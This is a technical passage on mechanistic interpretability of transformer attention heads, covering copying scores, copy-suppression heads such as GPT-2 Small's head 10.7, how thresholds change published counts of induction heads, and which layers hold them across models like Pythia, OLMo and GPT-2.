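The table shows steps 2 to 5, up to the rescaling, for three imaginary heads that put all their attention on *oar*. The example vocabulary has four tokens, and each list gives their values in the order *moss*, *tin*, *oar*, *elk*.

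| Head | Contribution to the logits | Mean subtracted | Negatives set to zero | Share on *oar* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies *oar* | 3, 0, 6, −1 | 1, −2, 4, −3 | 1, 0, 4, 0 | 0.8 |
| Leaves *oar* alone | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 2, −1, 0, −1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Suppresses *oar* | 3, 0, −6, 7 | 2, −1, −7, 6 | 2, 0, 0, 6 | 0 |

The last two heads get the same score, although one has no effect on *oar* and the other strongly suppresses it. The third column still shows this difference, but step 4 removes it.

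The rescaling is also confusing, because Olsson and colleagues give the range of their ratio as 0 to 0.5, but a plain share can reach 1. Perhaps they divided by the rise for the attended token plus the rise for all tokens, which would count the attended token twice. If so, a final score of 0 means that a third of the total rise falls on the attended token, rather than half as with a plain share. A head that raises the 25 tokens at random puts about 1/25 of the total rise on the attended one and scores close to −1 under either formula, so a negative score on this test doesn't show that a head suppresses anything.

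Another weakness is that the 25 input tokens aren't repeated, so an induction head has nothing to match and attends to its attention sink instead. Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token, which they describe as a mistake. The test therefore measures what an induction head writes when it is mostly inactive. Its output may be small then, but the ratio in step 5 doesn't depend on its size.

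Even so, the score correlates well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues also found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially those with the highest prefix-matching scores. These results support using the test to pick out strong copiers, but they offer less support for interpreting scores near or below zero.

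*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses a version that avoids most of these problems. It measures copying on the same repeated sequences as prefix matching, so the head has a match to attend to. At each position in the second copy, it compares the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token with its contributions to the logits of 512 random tokens that aren't in the sequence. The score is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the correct token's contribution is above or below the average for the random tokens. A head that suppresses the correct token gets a negative score, and a head with no effect on it gets about 0.

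This measure depends on attention as well as on the OV circuit, so a head that copies whatever it attends to will still score low if it attends to the wrong place. That is an advantage for finding induction heads, but it means the score can't measure how well the OV circuit copies in general. The eigenvalue score is better for that.

The two kinds of copying score can give different results for the same head. The eigenvalue score covers every token in the vocabulary and assumes the head's input is a raw embedding. An output score covers only what the head attended to in the test, as changed by earlier layers. A late head may read the attended token's identity from what an earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. Its output can then raise the right logit even though the path from $W_E$ shows little copying. The reverse happens when a head would copy a raw embedding faithfully but rarely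 receives one. The output score is more relevant for a deep model because it uses the vectors the head reads.

### Heads that suppress the match

In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them as unexplained. Their formula couldn't establish that these heads lower the attended token's logit, but a study of GPT-2 Small soon showed that some heads do.

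McDougall and colleagues examined head 10.7 of that model (layer 10, head 7). Earlier research had found that it makes the correct answer less likely on narrow tasks, which seemed an unlikely purpose for a head. McDougall and colleagues explained this behavior as copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict *love*, which is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to *love* and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for *war*.

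An induction head's query comes from the current token, while head 10.7's comes largely from the prediction that earlier layers have written into the residual stream. On repeated random tokens, both heads attend to the same token. After the second *tin*, the induction heads in the middle layers make *oar* likely, and head 10.7 can then attend to the earlier *oar* and make it less likely. A prefix-matching test can't distinguish this from induction. McDougall and colleagues measured how strongly each head in GPT-2 Small suppresses the correct token on repeated random sequences, and head 10.7 suppressed it most. It also ranked first for suppression in sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Across several model architectures, the heads that suppressed on one of these tests tended to suppress on the other, so the behaviour isn't specific to one task.

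Checking the weights one token at a time is a good alternative to using eigenvalues. One group of researchers built the matrix $M$ with effective embeddings and ranked each diagonal entry within its column. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token's effect on its own logit was among the 10 most negative of roughly 50,000, and for 98.86% it was in the bottom 5%. They also checked the QK circuit, using the vector for a predicted token as the query and effective embeddings as keys. For 95.72% of tokens, the strongest match was the same token.

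GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the QK result might only have shown that the head matches similar vectors. To test this, McDougall and colleagues repeated the check with effective embeddings on both sides. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds specifically to predictions.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour this account covers. They deleted everything the head does except for two things: it could write only in the direction that lowers the token it attends to, and it could do so only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They measured how far the model's output moved from normal (its KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) and compared this with the effect of replacing the head's whole direct output with an average:

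$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}} = 76.9\%.$$

This is an unusually complete account of a single head on ordinary web text, but McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when suppression switches on or how strong it will be. They also say their QK test idealises the head's input.

Studies of factual recall report similar results. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found that when a prompt names a country, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 mainly lower the probability of that country's name. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) lists the same two heads, along with heads 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8 of Pythia-6.9B, among those that favour a true answer over a false one copied from the prompt. A head can favour the true answer by lowering the probability of the copied word, even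 if it doesn't store the fact.

Why models learn such heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 Small's overconfidence, whereas most other heads raise it. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, the opposite of what one would expect. They suggest that suppression might limit overconfidence, correct naive copying by earlier layers, or cancel a tendency to predict the current token again in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The last explanation can't fully account for suppression, since they also found a weaker form of it in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

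In the small models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head is in the same layer as the copying head and can't read its output, so it can't be reacting to the copying head's mistakes. It seems to make fine adjustments to the copying head's effect instead.

There is some evidence from training that suppression develops after copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is *Mary*. Early in training, Pythia-160M picked the right name only 31.7% of the time, because a set of copying heads promoted the repeated one. The head that later makes the repeated name less likely then gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. Moving its fully trained weights into early versions of the models at three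 sizes, from 160M to 1B, recovered 35 to 68% of the improvement that training brings. However, this head suppresses the wrong name, while head 10.7 suppresses the name the model is about to predict, even when that name is right. The two heads may have little in common beyond the order in which they develop.

In larger models, suppression on this task is weaker. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, identified copy-suppression heads in six Pythia models using the weight tests from GPT-2 Small. They added up how much these heads reduce the model's preference for the correct name and divided by the preference itself:

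| Model | Suppression in logits | Relative to the model's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | about 1.1 | about 25% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.2 | about 5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | about 9% |

In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name overshoots its final value in the middle layers, then falls, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it peaks at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less correction because they form the answer more accurately. In four of the models they followed through training, suppression broadly rose and fell with the overshoot, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

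This doesn't necessarily conflict with Olsson and colleagues, who saw anti-copying heads only in their deeper models. They looked for individual heads on random tokens, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured a combined effect on sentences about names. A large model could have more suppressing heads with less influence. Neither group counted how many of the heads that pass a prefix-matching test are suppressors.

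### What surveys lose by measuring attention alone

Many studies do not score copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) ranks heads by the TransformerLens attention score. Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough, because a high prefix-matching score points specifically to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads also tend to copy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same argument.

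Both rely on *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, which removed heads from OPT-66B step by step, starting with those least important for a set of tasks, and tracked how much total copying capacity was left. The 2025 paper mistakenly says that the heads with the lowest copying scores were removed first. It reports that capacity fell almost in a straight line and concludes that nearly all heads must copy. Given the actual order, a straight line shows only that copying is spread evenly between important and unimportant heads. A tenth of the heads could hold all the copying capacity and still produce that line, as long as they were scattered through the ranking.

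Even if nearly every head did copy, it would only follow that a copying score can't find induction heads by itself, not that every head with the right attention pattern copies. Head 10.7, for example, has that pattern but doesn't copy.

Most heads that pass on prefix matching fail on copying in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, which uses a 95th-percentile cut-off for each score. About 51 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct exceed each cut-off, but only seven exceed both, so about 44 pass on prefix matching alone. If the scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 15 heads pass both and about 36 pass on prefix matching alone. Many of the heads that fail on copying may barely match prefixes at all, since a percentile cut-off lets through 5% of the heads in any model. Some of the others carry a user's stated opinion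 to later layers. The study identified 20 such heads in Mistral, of which five pass on prefix matching and none pass on copying.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled induction heads in Pythia models by their attention pattern and found that these heads read from earlier previous-token heads more strongly than other heads in the same layers do. This is good evidence that the attention arises in the expected way, but it concerns the QK circuit and doesn't show what the heads write.

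A direct copying score misses heads that affect the prediction through later heads. Inserting a head's output into another run, as Feucht and colleagues did, captures both direct and indirect effects but takes much more computation. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses less computation and scores induction, name copying and copy suppression separately, so a suppression head need not be counted as an induction head. For a survey of many models, the signed contribution to the correct token is probably the best addition to prefix matching, because it uses the same run of the model and needs only one more multiplication per head.

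## How many heads count as induction heads, and how the threshold decides it

Researchers score every head in a model, then choose a cut-off for counting a head as an induction head. Published counts mostly fall between 1% and 5% of a model's heads. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the studies use different scores and cut-offs, and some of the cut-offs would give a figure in that range for any model.

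### The published counts

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports the largest set of counts from a single procedure. It covers a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, several Pythia models, and two models from the OLMo family. One of the OLMo models, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu's test uses 2,000 inputs of 256 tokens each instead of the usual repeated sequence. Each input contains a random pair AB somewhere in the filler, then A again later. Only one token matches, so a head that needs two or three matching tokens in a row will score low even if it does well on a repeated 50-token sequence.

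Xu's score, called selectivity, is the attention a head gives to B divided by a baseline for the other tokens. In the printed formula, the baseline is one over the number of other tokens, which would cap the score at about 255. But the top induction head in the 124M model scores 681, so Xu probably divided by the head's average attention to the other tokens. Either way, a selectivity of 50 means that B gets roughly 16 to 20% of the head's attention.

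Other counts come from single models. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified 192 heads in a model with multi-head latent attention, a design that compresses keys and values into one small shared vector, using 50 passages of 64 tokens each from simple children's stories instead of random tokens. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) trained its own models and counted the heads with a positive copying score among the top 2% of each layer. *FlexModel* (2023), which describes software for studying models too large for one GPU, reports only "several" induction heads in Llama-2-13B.

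A blank cell in the table means the study doesn't report that figure. Most of the shares are the count divided by the total.

| Model | Total heads | Score | Threshold | Count | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | selectivity | 50 | 5 or 6 | 3.5% or 4.2% | Xu |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | selectivity | 50 | 11 | 2.9% | Xu |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | selectivity | 50 | 3 | 2.3% | Xu |
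| OLMo 1B | 256 | selectivity | 50 | 3 | 1.2% | Xu |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | selectivity | 50 | 4 | 1.6% | Xu |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | prefix matching | 0.3 | about 30 | about 3% | Crosbie and Shutova |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | prefix matching and copying | top 5% on both | 7 | 0.7% | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,024 | prefix matching and copying | top 5% on both | 15 | 1.5% | *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* |
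| Llama-2-13B | | prefix matching | | "several" | | *FlexModel* |
| Model with latent attention | 192 | attention after a matching prefix, on stories | | 5 | 2.6% | *Through the Bottleneck* |
| Purpose-trained model, 0.13B | | copying, among the top 2% of each layer | above 0 | 3 | | *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* |

Xu reports both five and six induction heads for the first model. The two Llama 3 rows differ by a factor of about four, probably because the second rule also requires copying.

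Researchers have published scores for two other recent families, Qwen and Gemma, but apparently no counts. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives the top attention score in each of three Qwen2.5 models (0.87 to 0.97) and three Pythia models (0.67 to 0.88). A top score describes only one head, so it doesn't show how many others come close to it. It also doesn't guarantee that the model can do induction. The top head in Pythia-160M scored 0.67, but the model predicted the repeated token worse than random guessing would.

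The total number of heads also depends on what one counts. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each of its 28 layers but only four sets of keys and values per layer, so the total is 784 if one counts query heads and 112 if one counts sets of keys and values. Surveys normally count query heads. Because heads in the same group share keys, two high scores in one group may not be as independent as two high scores in an older model.

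### The Induction Mosaic

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* covers more models than all the studies in the table combined, but it contains no counts of induction heads. Nanda scored the heads in about 40 open models for prefix matching on repeated random tokens and presented the scores as one heatmap per model. The horizontal axis shows the layer, the vertical axis shows the head's number within the layer, and the colour of each cell shows the score. Because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, only the horizontal position of a high-scoring cell is meaningful.

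Each heatmap is labeled with the model's name in EasyTransformer, an earlier version of the TransformerLens library, so a reader can load the same model and repeat the test. The accompanying text names only the small models that Nanda trained for interpretability research. One series of these has attention layers but no MLPs, and the others, such as solu and gelu, are named after the activation function in their MLPs.

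Nanda sets no threshold, so the *Mosaic* doesn't give the number or share of induction heads for any model. It also doesn't measure copying, so some high-scoring cells may be suppression heads. Counting coloured cells by eye is a poor substitute for a threshold, because the reader chooses a cut-off from the colour scale without knowing its value. Readers can also easily confuse the count with the share. Three high-scoring cells are 6% of the 48 heads in Pythia-70M, but 0.25% of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

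The TransformerLens notebook stores the scores behind this kind of heatmap as numbers, so anyone who runs it can apply their own threshold. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* introduces a browser for inspecting individual heads in a much larger collection, with more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

### GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers have examined it head by head for years but still don't agree on which heads are induction heads.

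| Source | Heads (layer.head) | Reason for listing them |
|---|---|---|
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 5.5, 6.9 | match prefixes and copy on repeated random tokens |
| *Interpretability in the Wild* | 5.8, 5.9 | "fuzzy" induction heads |
| TransformerLens | 5.5 | extremely high prefix-matching score |
| *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* | 5.1, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | largest changes in behaviour on repeated text |

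No head appears in all three sources. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 each appear in two of them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the sources have different purposes. *Interpretability in the Wild* lists only the induction heads that help the model pick the right name in a sentence, so a head could be excellent at induction and still be missing. The notebook needs only one good example. *Attention Mean Fields* ranks heads by how much their behaviour changes when text repeats, which favours heads that do little the rest of the time. The input also matters, because some induction heads in this model respond to a long matching prefix and others to a short one.

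The lists contain seven heads, or 4.9% of the model's heads, including two fuzzy ones. Excluding those two leaves five, or 3.5%. Selecting heads by attention alone would also include the suppression head, 10.7.

These names apply to one set of trained weights. Xu's 124M model has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small, but its induction heads are 7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10. None of them is on any of the lists for GPT-2 Small.

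### Three ways to draw the line

Studies select induction heads by a fixed threshold, by a fixed top percentage, or by looking for a gap in the scores. An invented example makes the differences easy to see. Two imaginary models have ten heads each, with these prefix-matching scores:

| | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 |
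| Model B | 0.70, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.28, 0.24, 0.09, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |

The rules give these counts:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Above 0.6 | 3 | 1 |
| Top 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Largest gap | 3 | 4 |

A study that applies one fixed threshold to both models could report either as having more induction heads, depending on the threshold. Model A has three induction heads at each of the three thresholds, because none of its scores lie between 0.08 and 0.85. Model B has six at 0.2, four at the middle threshold and one at 0.6.

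With a fixed threshold, the count can be anything from zero to all the heads, so it can measure how common induction heads are. The exact threshold is hard to justify, though, because 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are all reasonable cut-offs on a scale from 0 to 1.

**Fixed top percentage.** If a study takes the top $p$ per cent of $N$ heads, the count is

$$K \approx \frac{p}{100} \times N,$$

and the share is $p$ per cent before anyone runs the model. The scores decide which heads make the list, but they have no influence on how many do. A one-layer model, where induction heads don't form, would get the same share as any other.

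*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* uses a top-2% rule on 12 models with between 48 and 1,200 heads. The rule selects about eight of the 384 heads in Pythia 410M and about three of the 128 in Pythia 1B, whose heads are four times as wide. The count is lower in Pythia 1B only because that model has fewer heads in total, so it isn't evidence that the larger model has fewer induction heads. In GPT-2 Small the rule selects about three heads, so it can't include all five from the lists above.

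The study took the 2% figure from earlier research on function-vector heads, whose output carries a representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. It used the figure to separate a small group of strong heads of each kind from the many heads that do neither job, not to measure prevalence. A percentage rule suits this purpose because it gives groups of equal size. Crosbie and Shutova also selected heads by percentage, removing the top 1% and 3%. In Llama-3-8B, the 3% group is about the same size as the group scoring above 0.3. They also used 3% for InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads, but published no count of heads scoring above 0.3 for that model.

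*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* selects the top 2% of heads within each layer, with a minimum of one, so a layer with 50 heads or fewer always has exactly one selected. In a model with 12 heads per layer, that would be 8.3% of all heads, including one in the first layer, where the standard circuit can't operate. The study then counts only the selected heads with a positive copying score, so its final number can vary between models. But the selection itself would hide a large difference in induction scores. The highest score was close to 1.0 in the models with 0.13 and 0.5 billion parameters but well below 0.5 in the 1-billion-parameter model, so no head in that model would have passed a fixed threshold of 0.5.

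If a head must be in the top 5% on both prefix matching and copying, the count can also vary, up to 5% of the model's heads, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Halving every score in the model would not change the count, so it is still a poor measure of how strong the heads are.

**Gap in the distribution.** The researcher sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the largest drop. In Model A the drop from 0.85 to 0.08 is obvious. In Model B the largest drop is 0.17, after the fourth head, but there are drops of 0.15 after the first and sixth heads. If the fifth head had scored 0.31 instead of 0.28, those two drops would tie for the largest, and the rule would give either one head or six.

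*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more elaborate version. It plots the sorted scores, draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest, and finds the point on the curve furthest from the line, known as the elbow. It looks for the elbow only among the top 20% of heads. The number selected is then

$$K = \max(\min(K_{\text{elbow}}, K_{0.1}), K_{0.3}),$$

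where $K_{0.1}$ and $K_{0.3}$ are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3.

There are never more heads above 0.3 than above 0.1, so the formula keeps every head above 0.3, rejects every head below 0.1, and uses the elbow to decide which of the rest to keep. The lower limit is necessary, as Model A shows. The 20% restriction makes little sense for ten heads, and without it the elbow is at the fourth head, which is the first after the drop and scores 0.08. The 0.1 limit removes this head and leaves the correct three.

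This is largely a fixed-threshold rule, with an effective threshold that can vary from 0.1 to 0.3. It's probably an improvement on a pure gap rule, which always finds a largest gap even when the scores decline smoothly. But two models can end up with different thresholds, so a difference in their counts may partly reflect the cut-offs rather than the scores.

### Moving the threshold on real models

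Xu published counts at more than one threshold, so we can check whether real models behave like Model A or Model B. The last column uses a much lower cut-off, a noise floor that Xu set for each model at the 99th percentile of attention to randomly chosen positions. Xu reports these results as percentages, and the numbers of heads are calculated from them.

| Model | Total heads | 100 or more | 50 or more | 30 or more | 10 or more | Above the noise floor |
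|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | | | | | 26 (18.1%) |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 8 | 11 | | | 71 (18.5%) |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | | 3 | 6 | 11 | 33 (25.8%) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 2 | 3 | | | 12 (4.7%) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 3 | 4 | 4 | | 70 (27.3%) |

Pythia 1B resembles Model B. Its count doubles when the threshold drops from 50 to 30 and nearly doubles again at 10. OLMoE is closer to Model A, since the same four of its heads qualify at both 50 and 30. It has more induction heads than Pythia 1B at a threshold of 50 but fewer at 30.

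The shares of induction heads are not much more stable. At a threshold of 50, Pythia 410M has the highest share (2.9%), followed by Pythia 1B (2.3%), OLMoE (1.6%) and OLMo 1B (1.2%). Counting every head above the noise floor reverses the order of the first three, so OLMoE has the highest share, while OLMo 1B still has the lowest. A ranking of models by how many induction heads they have therefore needs a stated threshold, unless the difference is very large.

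The noise floor is too low to identify induction heads by itself. It is below a selectivity of 2 in every model, so a head can pass with less than 1% of its attention on the target. Such heads attend to the target more than expected by chance, but many could have little effect on the prediction.

Xu chose 50 because removing all 11 heads above that level in Pythia 410M reduced the model's accuracy on the test to zero. Tying the threshold to an effect on the model is better than choosing it arbitrarily, but the calibration is rough because the models do badly on this test even before any heads are removed. Pythia 410M gets 3.7% of the answers right, and OLMo 1B gets 1%, or 20 out of 2,000. The best threshold also differs between models. Xu puts it at 10 to 30 for Pythia 1B and at 100 for OLMo 1B, so using 50 everywhere is a compromise.

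The count can depend even more on how a study treats heads with more than one function than on the threshold. Xu first examined only the 30 heads with the most varied output in each of the smaller models, and 80 in Pythia 410M. Each head got a single label for the attention pattern it followed most strongly, such as attending to the previous token, the first token or the token after a match. This gave five induction heads in the GPT-2-style model, two in Pythia 160M and one in Pythia 410M.

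Xu then screened all 384 heads in Pythia 410M for induction, regardless of their other roles, and found 11 induction heads. This is more than in the GPT-2-style model, which reverses the order of the two models. The count rose partly because Xu screened more heads and partly because some induction heads have a second role. Head 11.14, for example, has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction, but the single-label method counts it only as a first-token head. Because so many heads in larger models use the first token as an attention sink, the single-label method is likely to miss a lot of induction in those models.

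If surveys published full score distributions, readers could try out thresholds for themselves. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* presents box plots of the scores of every head in its 12 models. Induction scores are broadly similar across the models, though as models grow, the top score rises slightly and the average of the top 2% falls slightly. Box plots suit this comparison, but they don't show how many heads score above 0.3. A plain file of scores, which every survey has to produce anyway, would let readers count them.

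### A distinct class or a matter of degree

Induction heads have a correct count if they are a distinct kind of component that a good threshold can separate from all other heads. Disagreements about the count are then measurement problems. But if heads perform induction to varying degrees, no single count is correct.

Olsson and colleagues allowed for both a continuum of scores and a group of heads clearly above chance, but they didn't count the heads in that group. The distribution was sharper in their small models than in their full-size ones, the largest of which has 1,600 heads. Their plots for the larger models highlight a sample of 100 heads, chosen with a bias towards high prefix-matching scores, so the sample doesn't fairly represent how many heads have intermediate scores.

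Some models do seem to have heads that specialise in induction. In OLMo 1B, two heads score above 100 and only one more passes 50. The strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, head 15.0, puts an average of 0.94 of its attention on the match. *Attention Mean Fields* ranks the same head 203rd out of 208 for how far it departs from its average behaviour on ordinary text, so it appears to do very little until something repeats. The set of heads above a threshold can also remain stable during further training. When the GPT-2-style model was trained further on a different collection of web text, the same five heads scored above 50 before the switch and at the end. This was a fairly easy test of stability, because the two collections are similar and the extra training was short.

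Below the top few heads, the boundary between induction heads and other types becomes hard to defend. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15%. The two types look separate at that cutoff, but in most models the function-vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so a top-10% rule would have put many of them in both groups. Bajaj and colleagues were evidently cautious about this middle range, because they excluded the 300 heads with the highest induction scores when choosing a random comparison group. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that is 29% of all heads.

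Having two scores makes a clean boundary even less likely. Olsson and colleagues give both scores for some heads in their 13-billion-parameter model, including these two:

| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates between languages | 0.85 | 0.20 |

They count both as induction heads. A copying cut-off of 0.5 would exclude the translation head. A prefix-matching cut-off of 0.8 would keep it but exclude the literal copying head, which is the more typical induction head.

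Even a head that clearly passes the threshold may do much besides induction. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) measured this in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, have the attention pattern of induction heads. Like Redwood Research's test of the two-step account, the study replaced the inputs that the account treats as irrelevant, then compared the resulting loss with the original loss, token by token. On its scale, 100% means the account reproduces the loss on every example, and 0% means it does no better than assuming the two heads don't matter.

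The minimal account, in which one previous-token head feeds the induction heads, reached 28%. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass on a token's identity raised this to 49%, and allowing matches on up to three recent tokens raised it to 55%.

Much of the remainder came from what the study calls parroting. Head 1.5 also copies earlier words that tend to recur, such as the name *Newport*, whether or not the current token has appeared before. Including the paths needed for parroting raised the figure to 73.5%. Without them, the account covered about 76% of the effect on text where induction helps, but only 46% on text where copying any earlier token helps. Head 1.5 is therefore an induction head by the usual test, but the label omits a substantial part of what it does.

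The role of a head can also change with the text. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that, in sentences about two people, later heads use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 mainly to locate where the repeated name first appeared. Altering the position information in the output of these two heads and the duplicate-token heads together had at least 88% of the effect of altering the later heads directly. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. On random tokens, the same two heads copy the next token, as induction heads do.

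On balance, the evidence suggests that being an induction head is a matter of degree. The term is useful for the few heads at the top of the ranking, and in a model like OLMo 1B there may be few borderline cases beyond them. In Pythia 1B, the count is 3, 6 or 11 depending on how much induction a head must do to qualify, and no measurement can determine where to set that threshold.

Treating induction as a matter of degree also makes it easier to describe changes within a model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training examples that promote them and compared heads' induction scores across versions of two small Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, scores moved by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger, apparently to compensate. With mixed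 changes like these, a count of induction heads might rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which heads crossed the threshold.

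## Which layers hold induction heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* gives a common summary, that induction heads generally appear in the early-middle layers. The study mapped the top 2% of heads in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, so the summary may describe Pythia better than language models in general. Maps from other studies mostly fit "middle" better than "early-middle", and a few fit neither.

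### The published maps

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ran six models on random 128-token blocks, each repeated once, and listed the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists ten induction heads in BLOOM-560M and nine in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The table numbers layers from 0.

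| Model | Layers in the model | Layers of the listed heads | Median relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 7, 9, 11, 12, 18 | 0.46 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 16, 16, 17, 19, 22 | 0.47 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 12 | 6, 6, 8, 8, 8 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4, 4, 5, 5, 8 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 3, 5, 5, 6, 13 | 0.16 |
| BLOOM-560M | 24 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 13, 18 | 0.40 |
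| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 24 | 9, 9, 9, 11, 11, 11, 11, 16, 16 | 0.46 |

Of Wang's 30 heads, 20 are in the middle third of their model, five are earlier and five are later. Four of the five early ones are in Pythia-2.8B. A top-five list covers 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 Small but only 0.5% of those in Pythia-2.8B, so it gives little information about where the larger model's weaker induction heads are.

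In the replication published with Olsson and colleagues, Lieberum picked out one head in each of two other models, and both are consistent with this pattern. Their relative depths are 0.44 in GPT2-XL and 0.38 in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

In OPT-66B, which has 64 layers, *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* found high-scoring heads only from layer 31 upwards, a relative depth of 0.48 or more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, Venkatesh found them in layers 14 to 20, or 0.50 to 0.71. In other models, the heads form no obvious cluster. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* lists induction heads in layers 4, 15, 17 and 22 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B. Crosbie and Shutova describe the high-scoring heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B as spread across various layers.

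Olsson and colleagues found that the position of induction heads varied with model size. In their attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In models with MLPs and five or six layers, they formed more often in the second-to-last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed before the halfway point. The results from these deeper models support "early-middle" for large models, but OPT-66B is larger and shows the opposite. Nobody seems to have explained the difference.

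In GPT-2 Small, studies that use a lower threshold will also tend to report induction heads in more layers, including later ones. *Attention Mean Fields* gives heads 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 scores of 0.90 or more. Heads 9.9 and 9.6, which move names to the output in sentences about two people, score about 0.45, and head 10.0, which does the same job, scores 0.35. A threshold of 0.6 excludes these three later heads, but a threshold of 0.3 includes them, which extends the model's induction heads to layer 10 of 12.

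*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* compared attention heads with a model of how people recall lists, in which remembering one item brings back the items studied around it. Heads that fit this model often emerge in the intermediate and late layers. This result doesn't contradict a map of induction heads based on exact matches, because the study looked for a looser pattern in which heads need not attend to one exact token.

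### Layer number and relative depth

Comparing models of different depth requires choosing between layer number and relative depth, which can give different answers. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Pythia-2.8B has 32. The median layer of Wang's top five heads is 5 in both, so the median relative depth is 0.42 in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger one.

Layer 5 of the large model looks like a counterpart to layer 5 of the small one, because each holds two of its model's top five heads. Layer 13 of the large model is at the same relative depth as the small model's layer 5, but it holds only one of the large model's top five.

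The median layer of the induction heads rises from 6 in GPT-2 Small to 17 in GPT-2 Large, but their relative depth hardly changes (0.50 to 0.47). The two Pythia models instead have similar layer numbers and different relative depths, so no single rule predicts where the heads of a third family will be.

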